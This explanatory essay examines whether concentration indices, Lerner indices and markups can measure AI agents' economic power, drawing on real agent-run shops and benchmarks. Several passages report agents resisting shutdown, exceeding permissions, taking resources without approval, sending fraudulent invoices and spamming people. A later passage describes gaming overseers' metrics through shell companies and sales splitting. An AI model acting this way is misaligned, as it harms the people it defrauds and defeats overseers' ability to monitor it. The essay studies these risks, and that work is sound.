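# Can concentration indices and markups measure the economic power of AI agents?

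## Why would anyone use market-power measures to gauge the power of AI agents?

Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price profitably above the competitive level, or to worsen its terms, without losing most of its customers. Economists and competition authorities estimate it with market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the Lerner index and markups. These measures were devised for firms run by people, but AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over many steps, now also buy, sell, hire and manage. Other researchers, mostly philosophers and AI safety researchers, argue that such agents may gather power nobody meant to give them. They have proposed few ways to measure that power, so the economists' measures are an obvious thing to try.

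Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI agent has gained power and to find a number that measures it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened the shop and put an agent called Luna in charge, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. After 13 days, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a text in Luna's own voice, revenue was growing, and Luna had secured consignment deals and launched a book club. Luna also hired two full-time workers, Fortune (2026) reported. By September the shop was losing money, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Luna had gained customers, suppliers and staff, but had less money than it started with.

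Revenue is one possible measure of an AI agent's economic power. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and had its system Steve-001 run them. Monthly revenue at one grew by 127.7%, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Profit is another possible measure, and it can rank the same agents in the opposite order. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, three AI models each started five real businesses. They had $1,000 of capital per business, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2 took 11 of the 12 orders and $698 in revenue, but lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost $89 per business, but came first because the test ranked models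 by profit. The Chinese financial site 新浪财经 reported these results in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

Claude's businesses took eleven of the twelve orders, but that 92% is not a market share. The businesses included a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, which do not compete with each other or with whatever the other models were offering, and each had outside rivals that the test did not count.

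All these figures describe businesses that agents run. They don't measure the market position of AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose Claude models power Luna, because a developer's share of AI model sales is a different quantity.

### The power that the arguments are about

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the most explicit statements of the worry about power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals. Money, computing resources, skilled labour and social influence all fit this definition. The argument is that because such things are useful for almost any purpose, capable agents with very different goals would all have reason to want them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

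Carlsmith presents the worry about power-seeking AI as six premises that end in existential catastrophe by 2070. Only the fourth includes a quantity. It holds that, if the earlier premises are true, some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways because of problems with their objectives. Its example of "high-impact" is the systems collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.

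The trillion-dollar yardstick measures harm, which is a poor stand-in for power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns has faulty objectives and, in certain storms, supplies only one. The damage could be large even though the system has gained no power, since it has not hacked into more computers or resisted the engineers who come to switch it off. A system could also gain power without doing damage, and that case matters more here. Carlsmith lists selling products and services among the ways a misaligned system could get money, and notes that its main route to power could be largely peaceful. An agent on that route might do no damage for years, and the yardstick would read zero throughout.

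Carlsmith concedes that the premises are too imprecise for real forecasting and encourages others to make them more operational. The theory is also incomplete. Turner and colleagues proved results suggesting that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offered this conjecture without extended argument. If theory does not settle whether agents accumulate resources, researchers have to check empirically, and for that they need a way to measure accumulation.

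Experimenters have so far measured how AI models behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the usual proxies, such as a model altering the chessboard when it is losing or overwriting the command that would shut it down. Recent benchmarks are more systematic. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. It puts models in charge of a Linux computer, sets the minimum resources and permissions needed for each task, and records how far the model exceeds them. Across 2,800 tasks with seven models, the corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. These rates measure how often a model misbehaves, and a model with a 5% rate could hold a great deal of power or none.

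Profit-seeking is a borderline case under this definition, because the answer depends on what the task needs. When the task is to configure a server, the minimum is fairly clear. In other tasks, acquiring resources is the goal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within months. The agent needs every dollar up to $1 million to complete that task. If the instruction is simply to make as much as possible, no sum exceeds what the task needs, so the resource clause of the definition never applies.

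In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents were each given that instruction, $300 and a computer. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Revenue after 72 hours was zero. Most people would say that these agents crossed a line, but the line concerned fraud and nuisance rather than acquiring more than the task called for, since the agents acquired nothing.

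Whether a benchmark counts an act can also depend on whether the agent had permission. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents seven office tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task has eight versions, of which five forbid the shortcut, one is vague about it and two allow it. Across ten models, the researchers found the behaviour they were testing for in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when they blocked the official route. Approval matters to a benchmark that tests obedience, but the transferred credits are worth the same with or without it, so a measure of power should count them either way.

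It is just as hard to infer an agent's motive from its accounts. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. If one agent running a shop saved its profits to pay next year's rent and another saved them to escape its owner's control, their accounts would be identical for a long time.

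The economists' measures are appealing largely because they require no theory of what the seller wants and use records that businesses keep anyway. As a result, however, they cannot distinguish between the two shop agents either.

### Market power and its four measures

A market here means the buyers and sellers of a product and its close substitutes. Economists call that set of products, and the places where they are sold, the relevant market. Competition, the rivalry of sellers for the same buyers, can push prices down toward marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose one more candle costs a shop $8 to supply and every shop in the district charges $12. A shop that drops its price to $11 takes customers from the others and still gains $3 on each extra candle. The others follow, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to $8. In the textbook case of perfect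 competition, the price falls to exactly $8.

A shop has market power to the extent that it escapes this process. If Luna raised the price of candles by a fifth and most buyers still paid, it would have some market power, but if most went to the next shop, it would have almost none.

Four numbers try to capture this:

- A market share is one seller's fraction of the sales, output, capacity or use in a relevant market.
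- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares and so gives a single figure for the whole market, up to 10,000 when one seller has everything.
- The Lerner index is the part of the price that exceeds marginal cost, as a fraction of the price.
- The markup is price divided by marginal cost. The $12 candle has a markup of 1.5 and a Lerner index of one third.

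Market share and the HHI measure how sales are divided among sellers, and economists must infer from that how much freedom sellers have over price. The Lerner index and the markup compare price directly with marginal cost, but outsiders seldom know marginal cost.

### Wealth, market power and power over people

The word "power" runs together at least three things that these numbers treat very differently.

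An investor might hold $5 billion in government bonds and small stakes in hundreds of companies, and trade too little in any of them to move a price. This person is powerful in Carlsmith's sense, since $5 billion helps with nearly any goal, but has no market power in the economist's sense. The investor's market shares are close to zero, and the investor sells nothing, so there is no markup to compute.

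The only pharmacy in a remote village is the opposite case. It has 100% of the local market, so the HHI is at its maximum, and the owner can charge more for painkillers than a pharmacist in the city could. But the owner may still earn a modest living, and has no such advantage over customers who live closer to the next village's pharmacy. Ranking by HHI would put the pharmacy far ahead of the investor, even though the investor is more able to buy a data centre.

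Luna's part in a dismissal is an example of another kind of power, power over people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Luna had dismissed an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. However, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna recommended the dismissal and that humans reviewed it and carried it out. According to Fortune, Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. Even so, Luna helped end someone's job while running a loss-making shop with a negligible share of San Francisco's trade in books and candles, and the shop's prices would not have revealed this power.

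Safety researchers worry mainly about a mixture of these. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe "resource control power" as the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise control resources that matter to humanity, including the ability to direct what other agents decide and where they go. This description covers wealth and authority over staff. It also covers market power, which involves the ability to withhold, since the village pharmacist's refusal to sell would cause trouble in a way that the investor's refusal to buy a bond would not. Levinstein and Rushing also note that standard examples of resources, such as money and political influence, are hard to turn into something measurable.

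High markups bring profits, profits accumulate as wealth, and an agent with wealth can pay people to follow its instructions. Measures of market power can therefore be evidence of power in the wider sense, provided that the agent can keep its profits and spend them. Luna meets this condition only in part, because it can spend from its budget only as long as Andon Labs lets it.

### What a good gauge would have to do

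Any measure of an agent's power, whether borrowed or new, must rise when that power rises, stay constant when it doesn't change, give warning in time, use data that someone can obtain, and be hard to game.

An AI agent's bank balance measures its wealth, but its reach over people and suppliers can grow while that balance falls. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance; GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm and a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 against $5,700 in sales. In the same weeks, it also advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

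Revenue is likely to fail the second test. A shop's revenue rises in December, or when the shop passes on suppliers' price increases to customers, without any change in what its manager can do. People soon stop paying attention to a measure that rises for such reasons.

The trillion-dollar yardstick can't give early warning, because the damage comes after the power. Early warning matters more with agents than with ordinary firms because, as Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system with long-term objectives could behave well long after deployment and misbehave only when its odds of success improve. The measure would have to detect the system's power while it was still behaving well.

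Of the data these measures need, posted prices are easy to collect and sales figures are somewhat harder, while firms mostly keep their marginal costs private. With agents, it is also unclear which sellers in a market are agents and which of those run on the same model, a problem competition authorities rarely face.

Gaming may be the most serious test of these measures. A planning agent with information about which measure its overseers watch can lower it without giving up power, for instance by splitting its sales among several companies with different names so that each market share looks small. Carlsmith mentions shell companies as one possible cover for a misaligned system, and expects more capable systems to be better at forecasting which attempts people will detect. A measure that works on today's shopkeeping agents could therefore fail on the more capable agents it was meant for.

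## What do market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index show?

If s₁ to sₙ are the sellers' shares of a market in per cent, the formula for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four candle shops have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a district's sales. The squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000, or 0.30 with the shares written as fractions. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight, so the biggest shop, with four times the sales of the smallest, adds sixteen times as much to the index.

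Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, credits this interpretation to the economist M. A. Adelman. For the candle shops the result is 3.3, so the district is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal shops. But very different markets can get nearly the same score. A market where one firm has 50% and fifty others have 1% each scores 2,550, while a market with four equal firms, none of them dominant, scores 2,500.

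The HHI can also fall while an AI agent's market share grows. Suppose the leading shop in a district has 60% of sales, a second shop has 30%, and an agent runs a third shop with 10%. The HHI is 4,600. If the agent triples its share to 30% by taking customers from the leader, the HHI drops to 3,400. A measure of the agent's power should rise in this case, as its market share does. The HHI is more useful for describing the competition the agent faces, for example whether it has one big rival or twenty small ones.

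### From concentration to margins

The best theoretical reason for squaring the shares comes from Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms sell an identical product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers will purchase the total output.

Let P be the price, Q the total output, qᵢ the output of firm i and cᵢ its marginal cost. If the firm produces one more unit, it earns P on that unit but pushes the price down slightly on all the units it already sells. Call this change in price P′, which is a negative number. The firm keeps expanding until one more unit adds nothing to its profit:

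P + qᵢP′ − cᵢ = 0

Moving terms and dividing by P gives:

(P − cᵢ) / P = −qᵢP′ / P

The left side is the firm's Lerner index. The right side equals qᵢ/Q, the firm's market share sᵢ, times −QP′/P, which is one divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. So each firm's Lerner index is its share divided by the elasticity:

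Lᵢ = sᵢ / ε

To get the average margin in the market, weight each firm's Lerner index by its share and add them up:

Σ sᵢLᵢ = Σ sᵢ² / ε = HHI / ε

Here the shares are fractions. If the elasticity is 2, the four candle shops have Lerner indices of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the weighted average is 0.30 / 2, or 15%. With candles at $12, the shops' marginal costs must be $9.60, $10.20, $10.80 and $11.40. The biggest shop therefore has the lowest costs, which matters for an objection discussed below.

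The average margin depends as much on the elasticity as on the HHI. A market with an HHI of 3,000 and an elasticity of 4 has an average margin of 7.5%, while one with an HHI of 1,500 and an elasticity of 1 has an average margin of 15%. Comparing them by HHI alone would wrongly suggest that the first market has the higher margin.

The formula also depends on firms competing by choosing how much to produce. If two firms with the same costs sell an identical product, compete on price and can each serve every buyer, they undercut each other until the price reaches marginal cost. The HHI is then 5,000, but the average margin is zero. Even a firm with 100% of a market may have to keep its price near cost if a rival could enter quickly and leave without losing money. The HHI can also understate market power, since ten equal firms have an HHI of only 1,000 but could agree to charge the monopoly price.

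The right model depends on the industry. In 1983 David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result. Chipmaking is closer to this case because new factories take years to build. An online shop that can reorder stock overnight is closer to pure price competition, and so far AI agents have mostly run businesses of this kind.

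Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that shares are a less reliable measure of market power for digital products than in traditional markets because elasticities are higher. Many services are free, switching is easy, and people use several rival services at once, so shares can shift abruptly. Hovenkamp's examples of fast entry include TikTok in social media and Grok and DeepSeek in AI. In the formula, a large ε means a small margin even for a firm with a large share.

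### Drawing the market

To calculate market shares, one must first define the market. Competition authorities usually do this with the hypothetical monopolist test. They start with a narrow set of products, such as candles in one district, and imagine that a single company controls all of them. Then they ask whether that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5%. If so many buyers would leave that the increase would be unprofitable, the set is too narrow, so they add the closest substitute and repeat the test. The relevant market is the first set for which the increase would be profitable.

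For the $12 candle with a marginal cost of $8, a 5% price increase raises the gain on each sale from $4 to $4.60, so it is profitable only if sales fall by less than 13%. If more than 13% of buyers would switch to online shops, the investigators add online shops to the market. A shop with 40% of the district's sales might then have a market share of 1%.

A seller's market share depends on how the market is defined, as a 1956 US Supreme Court case shows. The court had to decide whether the chemical company du Pont had monopolised cellophane. Du Pont made about 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane made up less than 20% of flexible packaging materials. The court chose the broader market and ruled for du Pont. Critics replied that some buyers may have regarded other wrappings as substitutes only because cellophane was already so expensive. If a seller has already used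 its power to raise the price, a test that starts from that price makes the market look too wide and the seller too weak. Economists now call this error the cellophane fallacy.

Even the product is hard to define for AI models. A company can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own computers, or it can pay for answers from a model that someone else runs. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) treats whether these belong to the same market as a separate question to settle before calculating shares. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that Google, OpenAI, Meta and others do not compete in generative AI in a single market. They draw on many layers of data and infrastructure, while authorities still define markets around current products.

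### The US thresholds

Competition authorities use the HHI mainly to decide which mergers need a closer look. The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30%. The companies can rebut this presumption with other evidence.

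A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the candle shops with 20% and 10% merged, the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,400, and the agencies would presume harm. They would also presume harm if a firm with 29% bought one with 2%, even in a market full of small sellers, because the merged firm would have 31% and the HHI would rise by 116.

The 1,800 threshold replaced the 2010 threshold of 2,500, and it stayed in place after the change of administration in 2025. Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*, a law firm note, reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had announced that the guidelines "are in effect". Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, also a law firm note, reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had kept them as well. Akimitsu still used 1,800 as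 the US threshold in August 2026, so the thresholds probably still applied in December 2026.

These thresholds apply only to mergers. An AI agent that took over a market by outselling its rivals would never trigger them.

### When the efficient firm wins

Concentration can rise for reasons that benefit buyers. Suppose buyers take 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and two firms each have a marginal cost of $40. In Cournot's model, each firm sells 20 units at $60, and the HHI is 5,000. Then one firm cuts its marginal cost to $10. It now sells 40 units and its rival sells 10, which raises the HHI to 6,800. Buyers now get 50 units instead of 40, and the price falls to $50.

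Economists have made this objection for decades, and Akimitsu summarises three recent versions, all from 2019. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton warned against inferring market power directly from concentration and called for studies of particular industries. Shapiro argued that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because it may have risen as efficient firms won customers, so the reason for the rise matters. Syverson stressed that the conclusions depend on how researchers define and measure market power.

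The objection is weaker if the concern is power rather than prices. In the example, the efficient firm's Lerner index rises from one third to 0.8, and its profit quadruples from $400 to $1,600. Buyers are no worse off, but the firm has much more money to spend however it chooses. An AI agent that could run a business far more cheaply than people can might gain resources this way, without cheating anyone. The increase in the HHI would correctly reflect the agent's greater power, even though a competition authority would have good reason not to intervene.

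A second objection is that many published figures cover the wrong markets. A US industry as a whole is seldom a relevant market, since few people travel across the country to shop. Suppose there are 1,000 towns of equal size, each with one shop. The HHI in every town is 10,000, but the national HHI is only 10. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales. The HHI in each town falls to 5,000, while the national HHI rises to about 2,500. Someone looking only at the national figure could conclude that buyers had less choice, when in fact every town has gained a second shop.

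Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Akimitsu reports that Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Benkard and co-authors found that the median HHI declined between 1994 and 2019 in narrow product markets of the kind used in antitrust cases. Other researchers had looked at broader industries and found that more than three quarters became more concentrated after the late 1990s.

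Those who still use the index mostly defend it as a screen, a quick first check for deciding where to look. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, note that authorities can use a concentration index to decide whether a merger needs further review, but also that today's share may mean little next year when products change every few months. Hovenkamp would keep using shares in digital markets but would require higher shares, evidence that they last, and other evidence linking them to market power. Akimitsu defends the index on different grounds, arguing that it is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution is hard.

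This defence works best when the likely mistake is a false alarm, which an investigation can correct. A screen is less useful if it tends to miss the cases that matter. Nobody would investigate an agent that, like the bond investor, was rich but had a tiny share of every market.

### Concentration in the AI supply chain

The most complete recent set of HHI figures for AI comes from Akimitsu. The figures cover companies and, in some cases, countries, but not AI agents or the businesses that agents run.

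Most large AI models run in the data centres of cloud companies. The chips in those data centres need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits next to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two. Lithography machines print the circuits on the chips, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light.

Akimitsu took the model usage shares from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The cloud figure comes from the market research company Synergy Research Group, the memory figure from Counterpoint Research and the packaging figure from TrendForce.

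| Layer | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Leading share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | about 1,150 | 8.7 | 19% | One platform on one day |
| Cloud | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% (top three) | Revenue stands in for computing capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | about 57% | Research company's estimate |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% (TSMC) | Research company's estimate |
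| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | 1.0 | 100% (ASML) | Market contains one maker by definition |

The model and cloud layers, which get most of the public attention, are below the US threshold of 1,800, and the layers that supply them are far above it. Rounding or missing data is unlikely to explain this pattern. Akimitsu squares only the shares of the firms that a source names, which in effect treats the rest as many tiny firms and makes every figure a lower bound. In packaging, the HHI would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if one rival held the whole remaining 10%.

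The boundaries of the markets matter more. Lithography scores 10,000 because the market includes only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nikon and Canon make older kinds of lithography machine, so a broader market would score lower. Akimitsu's narrow boundary is reasonable for the most advanced chips, which need ASML's machines. But it is less clear how far ASML could raise its prices, since only a handful of large customers buy these machines. Akimitsu concedes that a high share need not give a seller power over price when the buyer is powerful too.

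Further up the supply chain, Akimitsu measures concentration by country. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it. Treating all Chinese producers as one seller makes sense for exports, which the Chinese government put under a licensing system in 2023, but it is a poor guide to competition among those producers. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so the main danger is that China will withhold it rather than raise its price.

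### Three scores for the same layer

Akimitsu reports three very different HHI figures for AI models alone. Counting the frontier models each developer released in 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI, gives about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers. Usage on OpenRouter on July 20, 2026 gives 1,149, equivalent to about nine equal-sized providers. Grouping the 2026 releases by the developers' home countries gives 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries.

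Each of these figures is useful for a different question. Releases show how many organisations can build such models, even if nobody uses some of them. Usage shows whose models people and software choose. The country figure is relevant to a government that worries about depending on foreign technology, but it counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a single competitor even though they compete with each other.

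The country figure is also sensitive to small changes because it covers only 23 models released up to July 2026. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that produces 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. Moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower the HHI by about 340 points. The 2025 data are more reliable because they cover 164 models, 79 from China and 68 from the United States. Those two shares contribute about 4,000 points to the HHI, so the conclusion that two countries dominate does not depend on the small 2026 sample.

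The index also doesn't show who is ahead. On OpenRouter in July, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity and US developers' models for about 33%. Those shares add about 5,450 points to the index, and would add the same number if the two countries' shares were swapped.

### What should count as a share?

Thomas examines four possible bases for the market shares of AI models: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. According to Thomas, companies deploy models in so many ways that it is hard to find comparable data that cover the whole market. The four bases can also favour different companies.

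Turnover is the most familiar basis for market shares, and it comes closest to measuring the resources a company gains. But it leaves out free use, and it can assign market share to the wrong company. When a hosting service sells access to an open-weight model, the host gets the money and the developer may get nothing.

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers who reach a model through software usually pay by the token. Counting tokens measures use directly, including use of open-weight models on a hosted service. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 on the gateway run by Vercel, another company that routes requests to models. If closed models cost ten times as much per token, that 56% would bring in about 11% of the revenue.

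AI agents distort token counts further. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that agents accounted for 79% of the platform's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may call a model many times to finish one task and re-read its own work dozens or even hundreds of times. A model that is popular with agents can therefore gain a large share of tokens without gaining many customers. The 79% measures how much text agents send to models, not what agents sell, earn or control, so it is not a market share of AI agents.

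The platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many. Akimitsu's figure from July may already be out of date. It also leaves out everyone who buys directly from a developer or uses an app such as ChatGPT.

Downloads cover models that people run on their own computers, which the other bases mostly miss. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, using weekly data since June 2020. But one download can serve millions of users, and a programmer's test script may download the same model every night without using it. Closed models can't be downloaded, so their share would be zero.

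Web traffic has nearly the opposite gap, because it counts people who visit a chatbot's site, whether or not they pay, but misses software that connects to a model directly. That makes it the worst of the four measures for a market in which agents are the heaviest users.

Combining the four would not obviously help, because there is no agreed way to convert downloads into dollars. Nathan Lambert, who runs a public dashboard of data on open models, has looked for the best available figures and still calls measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). Large cloud companies probably host much of this use, but Lambert has not seen them break it down by type of model.

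Thomas concludes that when shares cannot be measured properly, the usual three steps of defining the market, measuring shares and assessing market power merge into a single analysis of competition. Investigators then have to look at effects, such as how many customers would leave if a developer raised its price or let its model get worse. Thomas calls for more empirical research, especially surveys. This approach is sensible for a competition authority with a particular case and months to study it. It is less practical for monitoring thousands of agents, since shares and the HHI were appealing because they could be calculated routinely.

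### Counting relationships instead of sales

Researchers can also work around the missing sales data by counting connections between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched for public documents about 36 model developers, dated November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships such as investments, partnerships and supply deals. To calculate an HHI, it defined each company's share as its fraction of all the relationships, counting a continuing relationship once for each month in which documents reported it.

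The index was 0.020 (200 on the usual scale) for the network of 3,677 companies, 0.036 (360) for relationships about models and 0.054 (540) for those about computing and hardware. The hardware figure is about one fifteenth of Akimitsu's 8,100 for advanced packaging, but the two do not conflict, because the network includes buyers as well as sellers and gives a small partnership the same weight as a chip order worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect concentration to be higher if companies are weighted by revenue.

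The relationships in the data seem accurate. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched their sources completely, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were unavailable. But the search started from model developers and used public documents in English, so it could easily have missed a little-publicized supplier that everyone depends on.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their HHI trended downward, which indicates falling concentration. The share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, both trended upward. The researchers list the upward trend in the reciprocal of the HHI as a third sign of rising concentration, but a higher reciprocal means a lower HHI.

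Both trends can be real. In a market of ten equal companies, the top 10% is one company with 10% of the relationships, and the HHI is 1,000. Suppose the market grows to 200 companies, where 20 equal ones hold 90% of the relationships and 180 tiny ones share the rest. The top 10% now hold 90%, but the HHI has fallen to about 405, because the relationships are spread mainly across 20 companies instead of ten. The market has become more unequal without coming under the control of fewer companies. The HHI is more relevant than the top 10%'s share to the worry that one actor could gain control, because adding many tiny companies barely changes it.

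RBB Economics, an economic consultancy, wrote *Generative AI* (2026) for CCIA, a trade association of communications and technology firms. The report found that prices were plunging, that market leaders were repeatedly overtaken, and that startups were capturing most new revenue from AI applications. It judged this "consistent with effective competition" and recommended vigilance rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation. CCIA lobbies for technology firms, so its choice of evidence deserves some suspicion, but Akimitsu's low scores for models and cloud are also consistent with competition.

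Frequent changes at the top are also the kind of evidence Hovenkamp asks for, since they suggest high shares do not last. Rapidly falling prices are weaker evidence, because the cost of running models may have fallen just as fast, leaving margins unchanged. Even a company that loses its lead keeps the money, data centres and staff it acquired while it was ahead.

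## What do the Lerner index and markup estimates show?

The economist Abba Lerner proposed the Lerner index in 1934 as a measure of monopoly power. With P for the price and c for marginal cost, it is:

L = (P − c) / P

The Lerner index is 0 when the price equals marginal cost, and it approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible relative to the price. Unlike a market share, it doesn't depend on how the market is defined. Someone who knows a candle's price and marginal cost can calculate it without deciding whether online shops are competitors.

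The index also has a simple link to how buyers behave. Suppose a monopolist that sells Q units raises its price by 1%. It earns 1% more on the units it still sells, a gain of about 0.01PQ. If the elasticity of demand is ε, it also loses ε% of its sales, and with each lost sale it gives up the margin P − c. The loss is about 0.01εQ(P − c). At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, because otherwise the monopolist could earn more by changing its price:

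0.01PQ = 0.01εQ(P − c)

Dividing both sides by 0.01εPQ gives Lerner's rule:

(P − c) / P = 1 / ε

A profit-maximising candle seller with an index of one third therefore faces a demand elasticity of 3. The rule also works for a shop with rivals if ε is the elasticity of demand for that shop's own candles, which is higher than the elasticity of demand for candles in general because buyers can switch to a rival.

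The rule assumes that the seller is maximising profit. An AI agent that sets its prices too low, by mistake or to win customers, will have a lower index than it could have. The index therefore measures only the market power that a seller uses.

The Lerner index also doesn't measure an agent's size. An agent with an index of 0.5 and sales of $10,000 takes in $5,000 above marginal cost, while one with an index of 0.1 and sales of $10 million takes in $1 million. The second agent matters far more for power in Carlsmith's sense.

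### Why a monopolist's customers seem ready to leave

Lerner's rule helps explain the cellophane fallacy, the error that critics saw in the 1956 du Pont ruling. Suppose buyers take 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and a monopolist has a marginal cost of $40. It maximizes profit by selling 30 units at $70, which earns it $900. At that price the elasticity is about 2.3, and the Lerner index is 0.43.

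Investigators who don't know the marginal cost now apply the hypothetical monopolist test. If the price rose by 5% to $73.50, sales would drop to 26.5 units and profit would drop to about $888, so the investigators conclude that buyers have good substitutes and add more products to the market. If they had started from the competitive price of $40, a 5% increase would have raised profit from zero to $116, and they would have concluded that the product was a market of its own.

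The buyers are the same in both cases. They look sensitive to price at $70 because the monopolist has already raised the price so far that any further increase would drive too many of them away. An elasticity of 2.3 can therefore indicate competition or monopoly, depending on how far the price is above marginal cost. An agent that had learned to charge the monopoly price would seem to have price-sensitive customers and little power.

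### Two ways to estimate a markup

In experiments, researchers can set the sellers' costs, so they can measure profits on a scale from the competitive to the monopoly level. In real markets, they usually have to infer marginal cost, which they do in two main ways.

In the demand approach, researchers estimate how sales respond to prices, then infer the markup by assuming that firms maximise profit. If a 1% price increase cuts candle sales by 3%, the Lerner index must be one third, so a $12 candle has a marginal cost of $8. With several products and rivals, researchers must also estimate how many buyers switch between each pair of products and make an assumption about how the rivals compete. Much of this work builds on a method that Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published in 1995.

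Estimating how buyers respond to price is hard because sellers often raise prices when demand is strong, which can make buyers look indifferent to price. Researchers therefore look for price changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a rise in the cost of wax. AI agents could make this easier, since an agent running an online shop can vary its prices at random and record how sales respond. But the assumption that sellers maximise profit is harder to defend for agents, because the worry about power-seeking is partly that nobody knows what agents are trying to achieve.

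The production approach assumes only that the firm produces its output as cheaply as it can. Robert Hall developed it for whole industries in the 1980s, and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski extended it to individual firms in 2012. It needs two numbers for a single input, such as labour or materials. The first is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input. The second is the share of revenue that the firm spends on it:

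markup = output elasticity / share of revenue

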